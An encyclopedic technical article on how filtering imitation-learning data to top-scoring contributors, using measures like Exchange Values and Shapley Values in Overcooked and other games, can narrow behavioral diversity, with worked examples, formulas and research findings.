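# Loss of Behavioral Diversity When Imitation Data Is Filtered to Top Contributors

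## Imitation learning from selected demonstrators

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act from recordings of people or other artificial agents performing a task. It suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to write as rules, such as driving, handling objects or holding a conversation. Large collections of recordings contain both good and poor work, so developers often train only on the demonstrators or examples they judge best. This usually raises the average quality of what the system copies, but it can also narrow the range of behavior in the data. The filtering may remove useful behavior, such as a second way of doing the job, a habit that certain teammates rely on, or a reaction to a rare emergency.

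The cooking game Overcooked is a small, well-studied case. Two players share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded pairs of online workers playing a simplified version in five kitchen layouts. They removed incomplete recordings and pairs that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 recordings per layout. Researchers still use this dataset. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains stand-ins for human players on 9 to 14 of the recordings per layout.

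In *Select to Perfect*, Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues (2024) used the raw recordings to estimate each player's Exchange Value, the expected change in a group's score when that player replaces another player chosen at random. They then imitated only the players above the median. In the Cramped Room layout, a system trained on all players averaged 153, and one trained on the selected players averaged 171. In Coordination Ring, the averages were 105 and 115, a gap smaller than the spread between training runs of the unfiltered system. Both systems cooked with copies of themselves, so the scores don't show how well either would do with a person.

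### Behavior cloning

These systems learn a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An Overcooked player has six actions at every step (four moves, standing still, and "interact", which picks up or puts down an object). The systems learn from trajectories, each of which records the situations and actions of one episode in order. Carroll and colleagues split each two-player recording into two trajectories, one per cook, to train a policy on a single cook's part.

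Behavior cloning trains the policy to predict the demonstrated action in each recorded situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) sets out the procedure: collect demonstrations, choose a model, choose a loss that measures the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions, then adjust the model's parameters until the loss is small. For policies that output probabilities, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the loss as the negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions:

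L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a | s)

The sum runs over every recorded pair of situation s and action a, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ gives to that action in that situation. A demonstrated action adds almost nothing to the loss if the policy gives it a probability near 1, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

Cloning copies mistakes along with skill because its loss does not distinguish between them. Suppose ten players reach the same spot in the kitchen. Six fetch an onion, three fetch a dish, and one walks into the partner. The loss for this situation is smallest when the policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the clone walks into its partner one time in ten. *AWLS* (2026) reports the same effect in a simulated bucket-handling task with 50 clean and 50 noisy demonstrations, where the cloned policy spread its movements over both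 groups.

Errors can also compound. A small slip takes the policy into a situation that the demonstrators rarely or never faced, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch between the situations in training and in use covariate shift. Some of the cloned cooks in Carroll and colleagues' experiments got stuck walking into each other, and the researchers had to add a rule that made a cook act at random after three steps in the same position.

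Filtering by contributor, meaning the person or agent who produced the behavior, adds a weight to each term of the loss. Franzmeyer and colleagues set this weight to 1 if the contributor's Exchange Value exceeds a cutoff and to 0 otherwise. If the cutoff in the example removes the player who caused the collision and two of the three who fetched a dish, the best-fitting probabilities become 6/7 for the onion, 1/7 for the dish and 0 for the collision. Filtering eliminates the collision, but it also cuts the probability of fetching a dish by more than half, even though that may be the right action when the partner is already carrying the last onion. This narrowing among good behaviors may not show up in average scores.

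### Contributors, trajectories and single responses

A filter can also keep or drop whole trajectories according to their outcome, or evaluate each response separately, where a response is one answer from a language model or one decision in a game. The choice of unit matters most when the same recording contains both good and bad work, as when a capable cook has a very weak partner.

| Unit of filtering | Good cook in a low-scoring pair | Poor cook in a high-scoring pair |
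|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Keeps everything the cook did, slips included | Drops everything the cook did |
| Trajectory | Drops the recording | Keeps the recording |
| Single response | Keeps the good decisions | Keeps the good decisions |

Filtering by trajectory is the simplest of these. Gammelli and colleagues describe a version that ranks trajectories by total reward and trains on the top k percent. In a team game, it credits everyone in a winning group, including players who contributed little, and discards a good player's efforts in a losing one. A contributor filter can keep those efforts. On the human Overcooked recordings, Franzmeyer and colleagues' trajectory filter scored 163 in Cramped Room and 102 in Coordination Ring, below the contributor filter in both. The gap was much wider on simulated Cramped Room data in which a quarter of the cooks worked against their partners. There,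 the scores were 41 with no filter, 65 with the trajectory filter and 104 with the contributor filter. In Coordination Ring with the same kind of adversarial cooks, all three methods did badly and the trajectory filter scored slightly higher than the others.

The drawback of a contributor filter is that it judges all of a person's trajectories together. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that individuals behave similarly across trajectories, and leave relaxing this assumption to future work. But human pairs in the Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) improved over successive episodes as they worked out shared strategies, so a low-scoring player may simply be new. Removing a contributor who falls below the cutoff also removes every habit that only this person showed.

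Quality also varies within an episode. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) points out that one trajectory may contain good decisions in some phases and bad ones in others, which is a reason to filter or weight decisions individually. That requires evaluating every decision, and in team settings often only the final score is available. Filtering at this finer level is practical with language models, because a developer can sample several answers to one question, check each, and train on the correct ones.

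### Three questions about what a filter costs

The worry that filtering reduces diversity covers three separate questions:

- Does the policy act in fewer of the ways that succeed?
- Does it cooperate worse with unfamiliar partners, meaning teammates whose behavior played no part in its training?
- Does it lose behaviors that are rare in the data but matter a great deal when the occasion comes?

A policy can have one style and still be easy to work with, like a cook who always carries onions clockwise but gives way to anyone coming from the other side. Carroll and colleagues saw something similar in Coordination Ring, a circular kitchen. Agents that had trained only with artificial partners usually acted as if traffic would flow in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. An agent that had trained with a cloned human kept to the shorter path when carrying a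 plate, but tended to follow the human's choice of route when carrying onions, and the people it played with could cope with that.

The opposite case is a policy that can use both routes and every pot but has not learned what to do when two cooks block each other in a doorway. It would score well on most measures of variety, but work in the kitchen would still stop.

Cooperation can also fail when the policy itself cooks very well. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. The policy ignores this preference and adds onions, producing worthless mixed soups. The paper proposes training the policy with both optimal partners and partners whose preferences earn lower scores. A score cutoff would work against this, because people who cook only with tomatoes would be among the first removed.

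No study appears to have measured all three drawbacks on one dataset filtered by contributor. The evidence comes from different settings, and a result on one drawback does not settle questions about the others.

### Variety and adaptability

Variety can belong to a single policy or to a population of policies. A single policy has variety if it sometimes goes clockwise and sometimes counterclockwise. A population also has variety if half its members always go clockwise and the other half always go counterclockwise, even though each member is predictable. Adaptability is the ability to choose the direction that suits the current partner, so a policy that picks its direction at random has variety but not adaptability.

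Teamwork often depends on conventions, which are ways to coordinate that succeed only if partners follow compatible ones. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. One agent, CoMeDi, was built to handle several conventions. In 2,349 of 5,000 situations that it met with human players, the play matched one particular convention with a probability above one half. People followed recognizable conventions much of the time, and no single convention covered everyone.

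Training with a varied population does not guarantee an adaptable agent. *PopGen* (2026) counted what Overcooked agents did with different test partners. With a partner that loaded the pot but never served, an agent called PopPlay served about eight soups per episode and handled almost no onions. With a partner that served but never fetched onions, it put about five onions in the pot instead. An agent trained only with itself served five or six soups with the loading partner and did almost nothing with the serving one. Agents trained with pools of partners using two other methods, FCP and MEP, also stuck to plating.

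How much adaptability matters depends on the task. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) added situations that unknown partners might create to training, and found that most failures with strangers in the original game came from poor coverage, meaning the agents had not met those situations before. In the redesigned game, complete coverage was not enough, and some challenges require partners to settle on a way of working during play. Filtering the data directly changes coverage. It affects adaptability less directly, because a cloned policy can learn to adjust to partners only if the remaining recordings show people adjusting.

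### The case for filtering

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that a perfect clone of a mixed group never beats the group's best member if all members face the same situations and contribute equally, because the clone's expected reward is the average of theirs. Under those assumptions, dropping the below-average members raises the clone's expected reward, which is the basic argument for a cutoff.

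Robot data provide a second argument for selecting demonstrators, based on consistency. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared demonstrations from two experienced robot operators and two inexperienced ones. In a simulated task that involves placing a square nut on a rod, policies trained on the inexperienced pair's data needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations as those trained on the experienced pair's to reach the same success rate within 25 seconds. A half-and-half mixture needed 13% more demonstrations than the value of each group's data alone would predict. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the inexperienced operators' data alone and 57% for the experienced operators'. So for a dataset of a given size, pooling demonstrations from people who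 work differently can itself make a policy worse.

The same experiments also give reasons for caution. Most of the gap between the groups was due to slowness, since the factor of 1.55 fell to 1.11 with the 100-second limit. When Guo and colleagues added inexperienced operators' demonstrations to an existing set from experienced ones, success rose at all four sizes tested. Adding 40 to a set of 40 raised success about as much as adding 18 more from experienced operators. Mixing lowers success when the dataset size is fixed, but filtering existing recordings also shrinks the dataset. In these tests, dropping the inexperienced operators' half of a mixed set would have lowered success.

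Skill labels do not always identify the most useful data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that choosing demonstrations by their effect on the trained policy's performance improved success by 38% over the base policy. It also found that the demonstrations people judged to be high quality were not necessarily the ones that produced the best policy.

Errors can also be removed without excluding contributors. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games by players rated up to 1000, then sharpened the models' probabilities so that they nearly always played the most likely move. This works like a majority vote, and the resulting model played at around 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve in this way, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues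 (2025) found the same effect in an artificial world of facts. They trained a model on 100 simulated experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, and it answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

The vote works only if people make different mistakes, since an error that most of them share will win. It can also reduce behavioral diversity even when every contributor is still in the data. In the kitchen example, a policy that always takes the most likely action will always fetch the onion, so it avoids the collision but never fetches the dish.

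## How contributors are scored and selected

A developer who wants to drop the weaker contributors has to score each one first, but recordings of teamwork usually come with one score for the whole team. For example, two cooks who deliver three soups earn 60 points whether they split the work evenly or one does all of it while the other gets in the way. Researchers call the task of dividing credit for a shared result the credit assignment problem.

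The simplest way to score a contributor is to average the scores of every team they played in. This mixes their skill with their partners' skill, so an average cook who happened to get three excellent partners will look excellent. Better methods compare groups that differ by only one member.

### Shapley Values

The standard way to score contributors in game theory is the Shapley Value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. A contributor's Shapley Value is the average change in the group's score when that contributor joins, taken over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time. For example, one cook alone might earn 40 points, another alone 20, and the two together 100. The first cook adds 40 points when joining first and 80 when joining second, for a value of 60. The second cook adds 20 or 60, for a value of 40.

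For n contributors, the value of contributor i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ mean[ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], with k running from 0 to n − 1

Here v(S) is the score of group S, and the mean covers every group of k contributors that leaves out i. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that no other rule satisfies the same four fairness conditions. One condition is that two contributors who would change every group's score by the same amount receive the same value (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*).

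Both papers study Data Shapley, which applies the formula to training data. There, v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the data in S, so the value measures how useful someone's data are for training. In a team game, v(S) is the score of the people in S playing together, so the value measures how well someone played. A very good cook whose moves are hard to imitate could rank high as a player even if their data are of little use for training.

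The formula requires scores for groups of every size, which recorded team games rarely provide. An Overcooked kitchen always has two cooks, for example, and a football team has eleven players. The number of possible groups also doubles with each added contributor, so 20 contributors can form more than a million groups.

### Exchange Values

Franzmeyer and colleagues swap members instead of adding them. For a group C of the usual size m that does not include contributor i, and a randomly picked member j, the Exchange Value is

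EVᵢ = E[ v(C with i in place of j) − v(C) ]

Every group containing i is equally likely to result from such a swap, so the formula reduces to a difference between two averages:

EVᵢ = (average score of groups with i) − (average score of groups without i)

Only groups of size m enter the calculation. With 20 cooks and two seats, that means 190 pairs instead of a million groups.

The two measures are closely related. If an empty group scores zero, rearranging the Shapley formula gives

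φᵢ = (1/n) [ v(N) + Σₘ EVᵢ(m) ], with m running from 1 to n − 1

where v(N) is the score of all n contributors together and EVᵢ(m) is the Exchange Value for groups of size m. In other words, everyone starts with an equal share of the full group's score, and their Exchange Values at each group size raise or lower it. For a game with a fixed number of seats, Franzmeyer and colleagues' measure keeps the one term that recordings can supply.

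Exchange Values sum to zero across the contributors in a dataset, so a positive value means that someone did better than the dataset's average, whatever their absolute skill. Even if every contributor is excellent, some will have negative values unless all are exactly equal.

Suppose four cooks, A, B, C and D, have played in every possible pair. A and B both walk clockwise around the kitchen and earn 10 points together. D walks counterclockwise and earns only 2 points with either A or B. C can walk in either direction, though less smoothly, and earns 8 points with either A or B and 6 with D.

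| Cook | Average of pairs with the cook | Average of pairs without the cook | Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.67 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| B | 6.67 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| C | 7.33 | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| D | 3.33 | 8.67 | −5.33 |

C ranks first despite not being in the best pair, because C works well with every partner. D ranks last by a wide margin. The scores do not show whether D is a bad cook or had no partner who walks the same way.

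### Missing groups and missing names

Few real datasets contain every possible group. A hundred players can form 4,950 pairs, or about 75 million teams of five. The natural estimate takes the same two averages over only the groups in the data, so it depends on who played with whom. If the recording of A and B together is missing from the example, their Exchange Values each fall from 1.33 to −0.33, while C's rises to 5.33. A cutoff at zero would then drop A and B, even though they form the best pair.

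If two people only play with each other, every team score that counts for one also counts for the other, so their estimates are identical. Distinguishing between them requires other information, such as what each person did during the game.

This problem is extreme in anonymous data, where each person seems to appear only once. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore sort contributors into clusters and estimate one value for each cluster from all its members' recordings. They choose the clusters to make these values differ as much as possible. They assume that a team's score is roughly the sum of its members' contributions. Pooling makes each estimate steadier, but it also gives a cook with an unusual and useful habit the same score as the rest of the cluster.

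In *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games*, Lei, Lee and colleagues (2024) score anonymous players in competitive games. They train a network to predict players' actions while learning a short code for each trajectory that represents the player's strategy. They then compute two scores. The first adds up how unpredictable the player's actions were and requires no game results. The second, the exploited level, is a strategy's average loss against the players in the dataset, excluding the games it won. They estimate it from trajectories with similar codes and need results for less than 5% of the data. Filtering on these scores improved imitation in Pong, Limit Texas Hold'em and Connect Four.

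The unpredictability score treats randomness as a sign of weak play. Lei and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium strategy is to play each move with probability one third, but they adopt it anyway. It is an awkward choice for diversity, because the filter would remove a player who deliberately mixes several good strategies sooner than one who always repeats the same opening.

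Another option is to skip individual scores. *MisoDICE* (2025) labels whole trajectories in mixed-quality team data by quality, then uses those labels to help train policies. This avoids having to divide credit among teammates, but a good player's work on a poor team again gets the team's label.

### EV2BC and its results

Once every contributor has a score, the selection itself is simple. Franzmeyer and colleagues call their method Exchange Value based behavior cloning, or EV2BC. Its loss is the ordinary cloning loss with a switch for each contributor:

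L(θ) = − Σᵢ 1[EVᵢ > c] Σ log π_θ(a | s)

The inner sum runs over the situations and actions in contributor i's trajectories, and the indicator 1[EVᵢ > c] is 1 if EVᵢ is above the cutoff c and 0 otherwise.

The cutoff c determines how much data is kept. The researchers set it at the 90th percentile in Tragedy of the Commons, a simulation in which agents draw on a shared resource. They used the 67th percentile in the combat game StarCraft and the 50th in Overcooked. The clones learned from roughly the top tenth, third and half of contributors, respectively. The 90th-percentile cutoff discards nine in ten contributors, many of whom may be competent.

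Franzmeyer and colleagues report that EV2BC outperforms both plain cloning and cloning only the best group trajectories. On the human Overcooked data, its lead was small, less than one extra soup per episode in either kitchen.

The simulated data with adversarial cooks gave much more varied results. EV2BC led clearly in Cramped Room, but in Coordination Ring it averaged 12.4 points, while cloning the best groups averaged 14.6. Both methods averaged less than one soup per episode there, and the difference between them is about one soup every nine episodes. One possible explanation is that a cook who blocks the ring-shaped corridor stops nearly all work. Most recordings would then end with similar, very low scores, making it hard to tell good cooks from bad ones.

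Copies of one policy controlled every player in these tests, so filtering could have raised the scores without removing any poor players. Suppose three-quarters of the contributors walk clockwise, the rest walk counterclockwise, and both groups are equally skilled. A pair earns 10 points if their directions match and 2 if they don't. A policy cloned from all the data picks a direction at random in the same proportions, so two copies match in 62.5% of episodes and average 7 points. After a filter removes the minority, the copies always match and average 10.

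The reported results are team scores, which don't measure how varied the clones' behavior was before and after filtering.

### Working conventions below the cutoff

Cook D had an Exchange Value of −5.33. Suppose we add a fifth cook, E, who plays just as D does and earns 10 with D, 6 with C and 2 with A or B. D's value rises to −1, even though D hasn't changed. Adding a sixth cook of the same kind, F, makes D's value positive.

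| Cooks in the dataset | A and B | C | D and those who play like D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.33 | 2.67 | −5.33 |
| A, B, C, D, E | −0.17 | 2.33 | −1.00 |
| A, B, C, D, E, F | −1.40 | 1.60 | 0.40 |

With a cutoff at zero, the filter removes D from the four-cook dataset. It removes everyone except C from the five-cook dataset, including both pairs that earn 10 points. In the six-cook dataset, it keeps D, E and F and removes A and B. Each pair's score is the same in all three datasets. Only the number of people following each convention changes, and that determines which of two equally good conventions disappears from the training data.

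The general pattern is easy to derive for a large population with two conventions. Let a share p of contributors follow one convention and the rest the other, and let matched pairs earn M and mismatched pairs m. A contributor in the first group then has an Exchange Value of

(M − m)(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This value is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below. With M = 10, m = 2 and an 80–20 split, it is about +1 for members of the majority and −3.8 for members of the minority. Contributors in the minority can fall below the cutoff even if their convention is better. Their average would equal the majority's only if their matched pairs earned 34 points per episode, more than three times the 10 points that the majority's matched pairs earn.

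*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating clone invariant if adding an exact copy of a strategy leaves all the ratings unchanged and the copy is rated the same as the original. Simple average scores and Elo, the rating used in chess, lack this property. Exchange Values are differences between averages, so they lack it too, as the example shows. The paper gives Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models on prompts of their choice, as a practical case. Someone could raise a model's rating there by submitting many similar prompts on which it does well.

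Marris and colleagues construct a clone-invariant rating for games with any number of players, including games where the players' interests partly coincide. They rate each strategy by how much a player would lose by switching to it from a stable joint way of playing. The calculation requires the payoff of every combination of strategies, including a strategy paired with itself. Recordings of people rarely provide all of these payoffs, since a person can't be their own partner. They tested the ratings on tasks such as evaluating language models, which is quite different from choosing whom to imitate.

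It is reasonable to let popularity count if a policy will work with partners drawn from the same population, because a convention that most of them follow is more useful. In the four-cook dataset, someone who plays like A averages 6.67 with the other cooks and someone who plays like D averages 3.33, so a developer who has to pick one style should pick A's. This argument is weaker if the contributors are not representative of future partners, as when a company records its own staff and sells the system elsewhere. It also depends on the policy having to settle on one style. A policy that recognized its partner's direction could earn 10 points with A, B or D, but it could hardly learn to do so by imitation from a dataset without counterclockwise cooks.

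### Few recordings and lucky outcomes

Even in a game with no conventions at all, scores computed from a handful of recordings are partly luck, and picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest people. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analyze this effect, called the winner's curse, in rankings of language models. Each model's average score is an unbiased estimate when taken alone. The score of whichever model comes first is too high on average, because its position depends partly on favorable errors. For models of equal ability, they prove that the expected excess is close to

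δ / √N

where N is the number of test tasks and δ depends on how noisy the scores are and how many models compete. Halving the excess takes four times as many tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems, the two models that shared first place solved 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 percentage points of that.

Human contributors often have far fewer than 500 recordings. If 20 equally good cooks have four recordings each, and their scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 40 points, the best average will be about 37 points above the true mean, and the upper half of the cooks will appear to outperform the lower half by about 30. A median cutoff would discard half the data without selecting better cooks. With 100 recordings each, the best average would be only about 7 points too high.

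Some people contribute much more data than others, and a strict cutoff favors those who contribute little. Suppose all the cooks have the same true average and the cutoff is 20 points above it. About 16% of those with four recordings would pass by luck, but practically none of those with 100 would, so the developer would know very little about nearly everyone who passed. A median cutoff is less prone to this because equally good cooks would each have an even chance of passing, however many recordings they had.

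A simple check is to choose contributors using half of their recordings and then score them on the other half. Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of the test tasks from 14 benchmarks and checked the scores on the other half. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points, and their statistical correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. The correction adjusts the scores at each rank but does not identify which contributors the ranking placed too high.

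Luck can do more damage if the filter selects single episodes by outcome. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a small gambling example with three actions, each of which makes up a third of the data. One action always pays 1. Another is a bet that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If a developer keeps only the episodes that paid exactly 1, two-thirds of them show the safe action and one-third show the bet. A policy cloned from these episodes earns

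(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

on average, while always choosing the safe action would earn 1. More data would not help, because the filter removes every losing bet, however many there are. In the remaining data the bet never loses.

The effect can be stronger when high returns are rare. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a certain return of 10 and a 1% chance of 100. A policy trained only on the highest-return data will learn to gamble, although the gamble returns 1 on average.

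Scoring contributors instead of episodes offers some protection against selecting people for luck. Someone who always made Paster and colleagues' bet and appeared in five recordings would have to win all five to match a person who always played safe, a 1 in 32 chance. With one recording per person, filtering contributors is the same as filtering episodes. Overcooked has no built-in randomness, but a partner's choices can have the same effect. A cook who barges through doorways looks efficient if the recorded partners happen to step aside.

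Paster and colleagues' remedy is to group trajectories by behavior, without letting the groups carry information about luck, and to judge each trajectory by its group's average return. Their policy scored the maximum of 1.0 in the gambling task, while a policy trained to act as if it would achieve a high return scored about zero. In Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, their policy scored 0.99 and the other scored 0.80. Yang and colleagues object that this method still mixes behaviors that share only their average return. If one group of cooks always goes left, another always goes right, and both get the same average return, a policy given only that average as its target will blend the two.

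### Contributions that do not add up

A ranking of individuals is most useful if a team's score is the sum of its members' personal contributions, because the best team then consists of the people with the highest values. In a pair game, a quick way to test this assumption is to swap partners between two teams and see whether their combined score stays the same. In the four-cook example, AB and CD earn 16 points together. After A and D trade places, the new teams, BD and AC, earn 10.

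The ranking is therefore wrong. C has the highest Exchange Value and A is tied for second, but together they earn 8 points, while A and B earn 10. The additive model that best fits all six scores predicts 9 for A and C and 8 for A and B, which reverses their order.

Additivity can also fail in the training data, regardless of how well the contributors play together. In the robot demonstrations that Guo and colleagues used, no two operators worked as a team, but the half-and-half mixture still needed more demonstrations than the operators' separate values predicted. The excess stayed between 13% and 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. It was also 14% when training drew every demonstration equally often, so the inexperienced operators' longer recordings did not cause it. In a second task, moving a can between bins, the excess was 9%.

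Pooling demonstrations from two good contributors can also make a policy worse. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on a single experienced operator had odds of success about 1.8 times as high as a policy trained on both experienced operators. Scoring each operator separately doesn't reveal this loss, because it only appears when a policy is trained on both.

Selection can also fail when the selected contributors are too much alike. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three data owners and a test that covers three topics equally. In one version, each owner has data on a different topic, so any two of them together reach an accuracy of 2/3. In the other, owners 1 and 2 both have data on the same two topics, and owner 3 has data on the third. Owners 1 and 2 together still reach 2/3, but owners 1 and 3 together reach 1. All three owners have a Shapley Value of 1/3 in both versions,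 so someone who knows only those values cannot tell whether replacing owner 2 with owner 3 would help. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about how accuracy depends on the data, comparing two datasets using only Shapley Values can be no better than guessing.

Tian and colleagues attribute the problem to ranking examples by their individual scores. If one example scores high, a near-identical one does too, so taking the top of the list selects both. This sometimes yields several copies of the same data or examples from only one category. The researchers propose scoring each example on every test question it might help with, then choosing examples one at a time and giving less credit for questions that earlier choices already cover. In the kitchen, a fifth clockwise cook would then count for less than the first counterclockwise one.

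Guo and colleagues' finding seems to suggest the opposite, since their policies did worse when the data combined different operators. The results may differ because the contributors add different things. Data on a new topic give the model examples where it previously had none. A second operator who handles the same nut differently adds a competing response to a situation the first operator already covered, and a cloned policy can keep switching back and forth between the two. A counterclockwise cook does some of both, showing a competing route through an empty kitchen and also the only workable response to a partner coming from the other side.

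Individual scores are most reliable when the data divide clearly into good and bad. Wang and colleagues prove that selection by Shapley Value is optimal if two conditions hold. Replacing any bad item with a good one must never lower the result, whatever else is in the set, and the number of items kept must equal the number of good ones. Data that include cooks who work against their partners come close to meeting the first condition, which is consistent with the large gain from EV2BC on the adversarial data in Cramped Room. The condition fails among cooks with different conventions. In the five-cook dataset, D has a lower Exchange Value than A, but replacing D with A in the team with E lowers the team's score from 10 points to 2.

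## How a cutoff changes the distribution of behavior

Once a developer has scored the contributors, the cutoff determines whose recordings stay in the training data. A cloned policy then learns how often people take each action in those recordings. Bayes' rule connects the new frequencies to the old ones:

π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) × P(pass | s, a) / P(pass | s)

Here π_old(a | s) is how often people in the full dataset take action a in situation s. P(pass | s, a) is the chance that a recording with that action in that situation passes the cutoff, and P(pass | s) is the average of that chance over all the actions people take there. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives this formula for a policy cloned from the highest-scoring trajectories. It also holds for a contributor filter, where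 a recording passes if its contributor does.

In the earlier kitchen example, the filter kept all six players who fetched an onion and one of the three who fetched a dish, but removed the one who walked into the partner, so the average pass rate was 0.7. By the formula, fetching an onion makes up 0.6 × 1 / 0.7 = 0.86 of the filtered data and fetching a dish makes up 0.3 × (1/3) / 0.7 = 0.14, which match the 6/7 and 1/7 found by counting.

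The filter changes the policy's ideal probabilities only when actions in the same situation have different pass rates. If every action there has a 5% chance of passing, the filter discards 95% of the data for that situation but leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one action passes half as often as another, its odds against the other fall by half, whatever the reason for the difference. Whether a recording passes also depends on everything else in it, including later mistakes, the partner's skill and luck. Fetching a dish could be the right move and still have a low pass rate because the cooks who do it tend to have slow partners.

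The filter also changes how often each situation appears in the data. If pairs who block each other in a doorway rarely reach a high score, the filter removes most recordings of blocked doorways, along with the examples of people clearing them.

### A limit on the overall shift

The fraction of trajectories that pass, p, determines how far the filter moves their distribution. A standard measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new distribution. Each trajectory that passes becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so the logarithm is the same for all of them, and

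KL(new ‖ old) = log(1/p)

*Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper on storing uncertain readings of scanned text, uses the same identity and proves that no other distribution over only the retained items is closer to the original. A plain cutoff therefore changes the distribution as little as possible while excluding the rejected trajectories, and favoring some of the remaining ones would change it more.

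The result also limits the shift in any feature of a trajectory, such as the direction a cook walks or the number of soups delivered. *Model averaging approaches to data subset selection* (2023) sets out a theorem which implies that KL divergence can't increase when each trajectory is reduced to a feature, so the shift in any feature is at most log(1/p). With natural logarithms, the limit is 0.69 if half the trajectories pass, 1.10 if a third pass and 2.30 if a tenth pass. Franzmeyer and colleagues kept roughly these fractions of contributors in their three environments.

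This limit does little to protect rare behaviors. Removing only a style that appears in 10% of trajectories gives a divergence of 0.11, and removing only one that appears in 1% gives 0.01. The fraction p also limits each behavior's share, which can grow by at most a factor of 1/p and can fall to zero only if it starts at 1 − p or less. If half the trajectories pass, for example, no behavior can more than double its share, but any behavior found in half or fewer of the original trajectories can disappear.

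The shift in a particular situation s can exceed log(1/p), because the limit there is log(1/P(pass | s)). If only 1% of the trajectories that reach a blocked doorway pass the cutoff, the limit for the actions taken there is 4.6, even if half of all trajectories pass. These limits apply to the data, and a policy trained on the data can drift further because its own errors take it into new situations.

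### Two filters with opposite effects

Suppose 100 equally active contributors use three styles, and the cutoff treats the styles differently.

| Style | Contributors | Pass rate | Contributors kept | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70% | 42 | 87.5% |
| B | 30 | 20% | 6 | 12.5% |
| C | 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

One way to summarize the change is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the style of a randomly chosen contributor is:

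H = − Σ share × ln(share)

The exponential of entropy is the effective number of styles, meaning the number of equally common styles that would have the same entropy. In this example, it falls from 2.45 to 1.46. Two styles remain, but one is so much more common that the effective number is closer to one than to two.

The filter keeps 48% of contributors, so the total KL divergence is log(1/0.48) = 0.73. The change in the shares of the three styles accounts for 0.22 of this. The other 0.51 comes from selection within styles A and B, such as keeping the faster cooks. A developer who measures only the mix of styles will miss this 0.51.

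Filtering can also increase diversity. Suppose 80 contributors use one style and 20 use another, and the filter keeps 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. Eight people remain in each group, and the effective number of styles rises from 1.65 to 2. The KL divergence due to the changed shares is again 0.22, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a filter has widened or narrowed behavior.

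With two styles in an 80–20 split, a filter increases diversity if the minority's pass rate is between 1 and 16 times the majority's. The groups become equal at four times, and above 16 times the former minority makes up more than 80% of the filtered data. The minority could have the higher pass rate if most people use an easy, mediocre method and a few have mastered a better one. When success depends on matching a partner's convention, the result is more likely to resemble the three-style example, because contributors whose convention few others share get lower team scores.

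### Situations in which nothing passes

Bayes' rule gives no answer for a situation in which no recording passes, because P(pass | s) is then zero. The clone has no examples from that situation and must extrapolate from others. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore state a coverage condition for top-percent cloning, which keeps the fraction ρ of trajectories with the highest return (total reward):

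P(return ≥ cutoff | s) ≥ α for every situation s

Here α is some minimum chance above zero. Every situation must have some chance of appearing in a passing trajectory, so common situations and high average scores are not enough. The formal theorem states a coverage condition only for starting situations.

If the game has no randomness and the policy matches the filtered data perfectly, it will earn at least the cutoff score on average. With some randomness, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that it will fall short of the cutoff by no more than

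ε (1/α + 2) H²

where H is the number of steps, now standing for length instead of entropy, and ε is the largest chance that a step has an unexpected result. Each step earns at most one point. For 10 steps and ε = 0.001, the maximum shortfall is 1.2 points if α is 0.1. If α is 0.01, it is 10.2 points, more than anyone can earn, so the guarantee says nothing.

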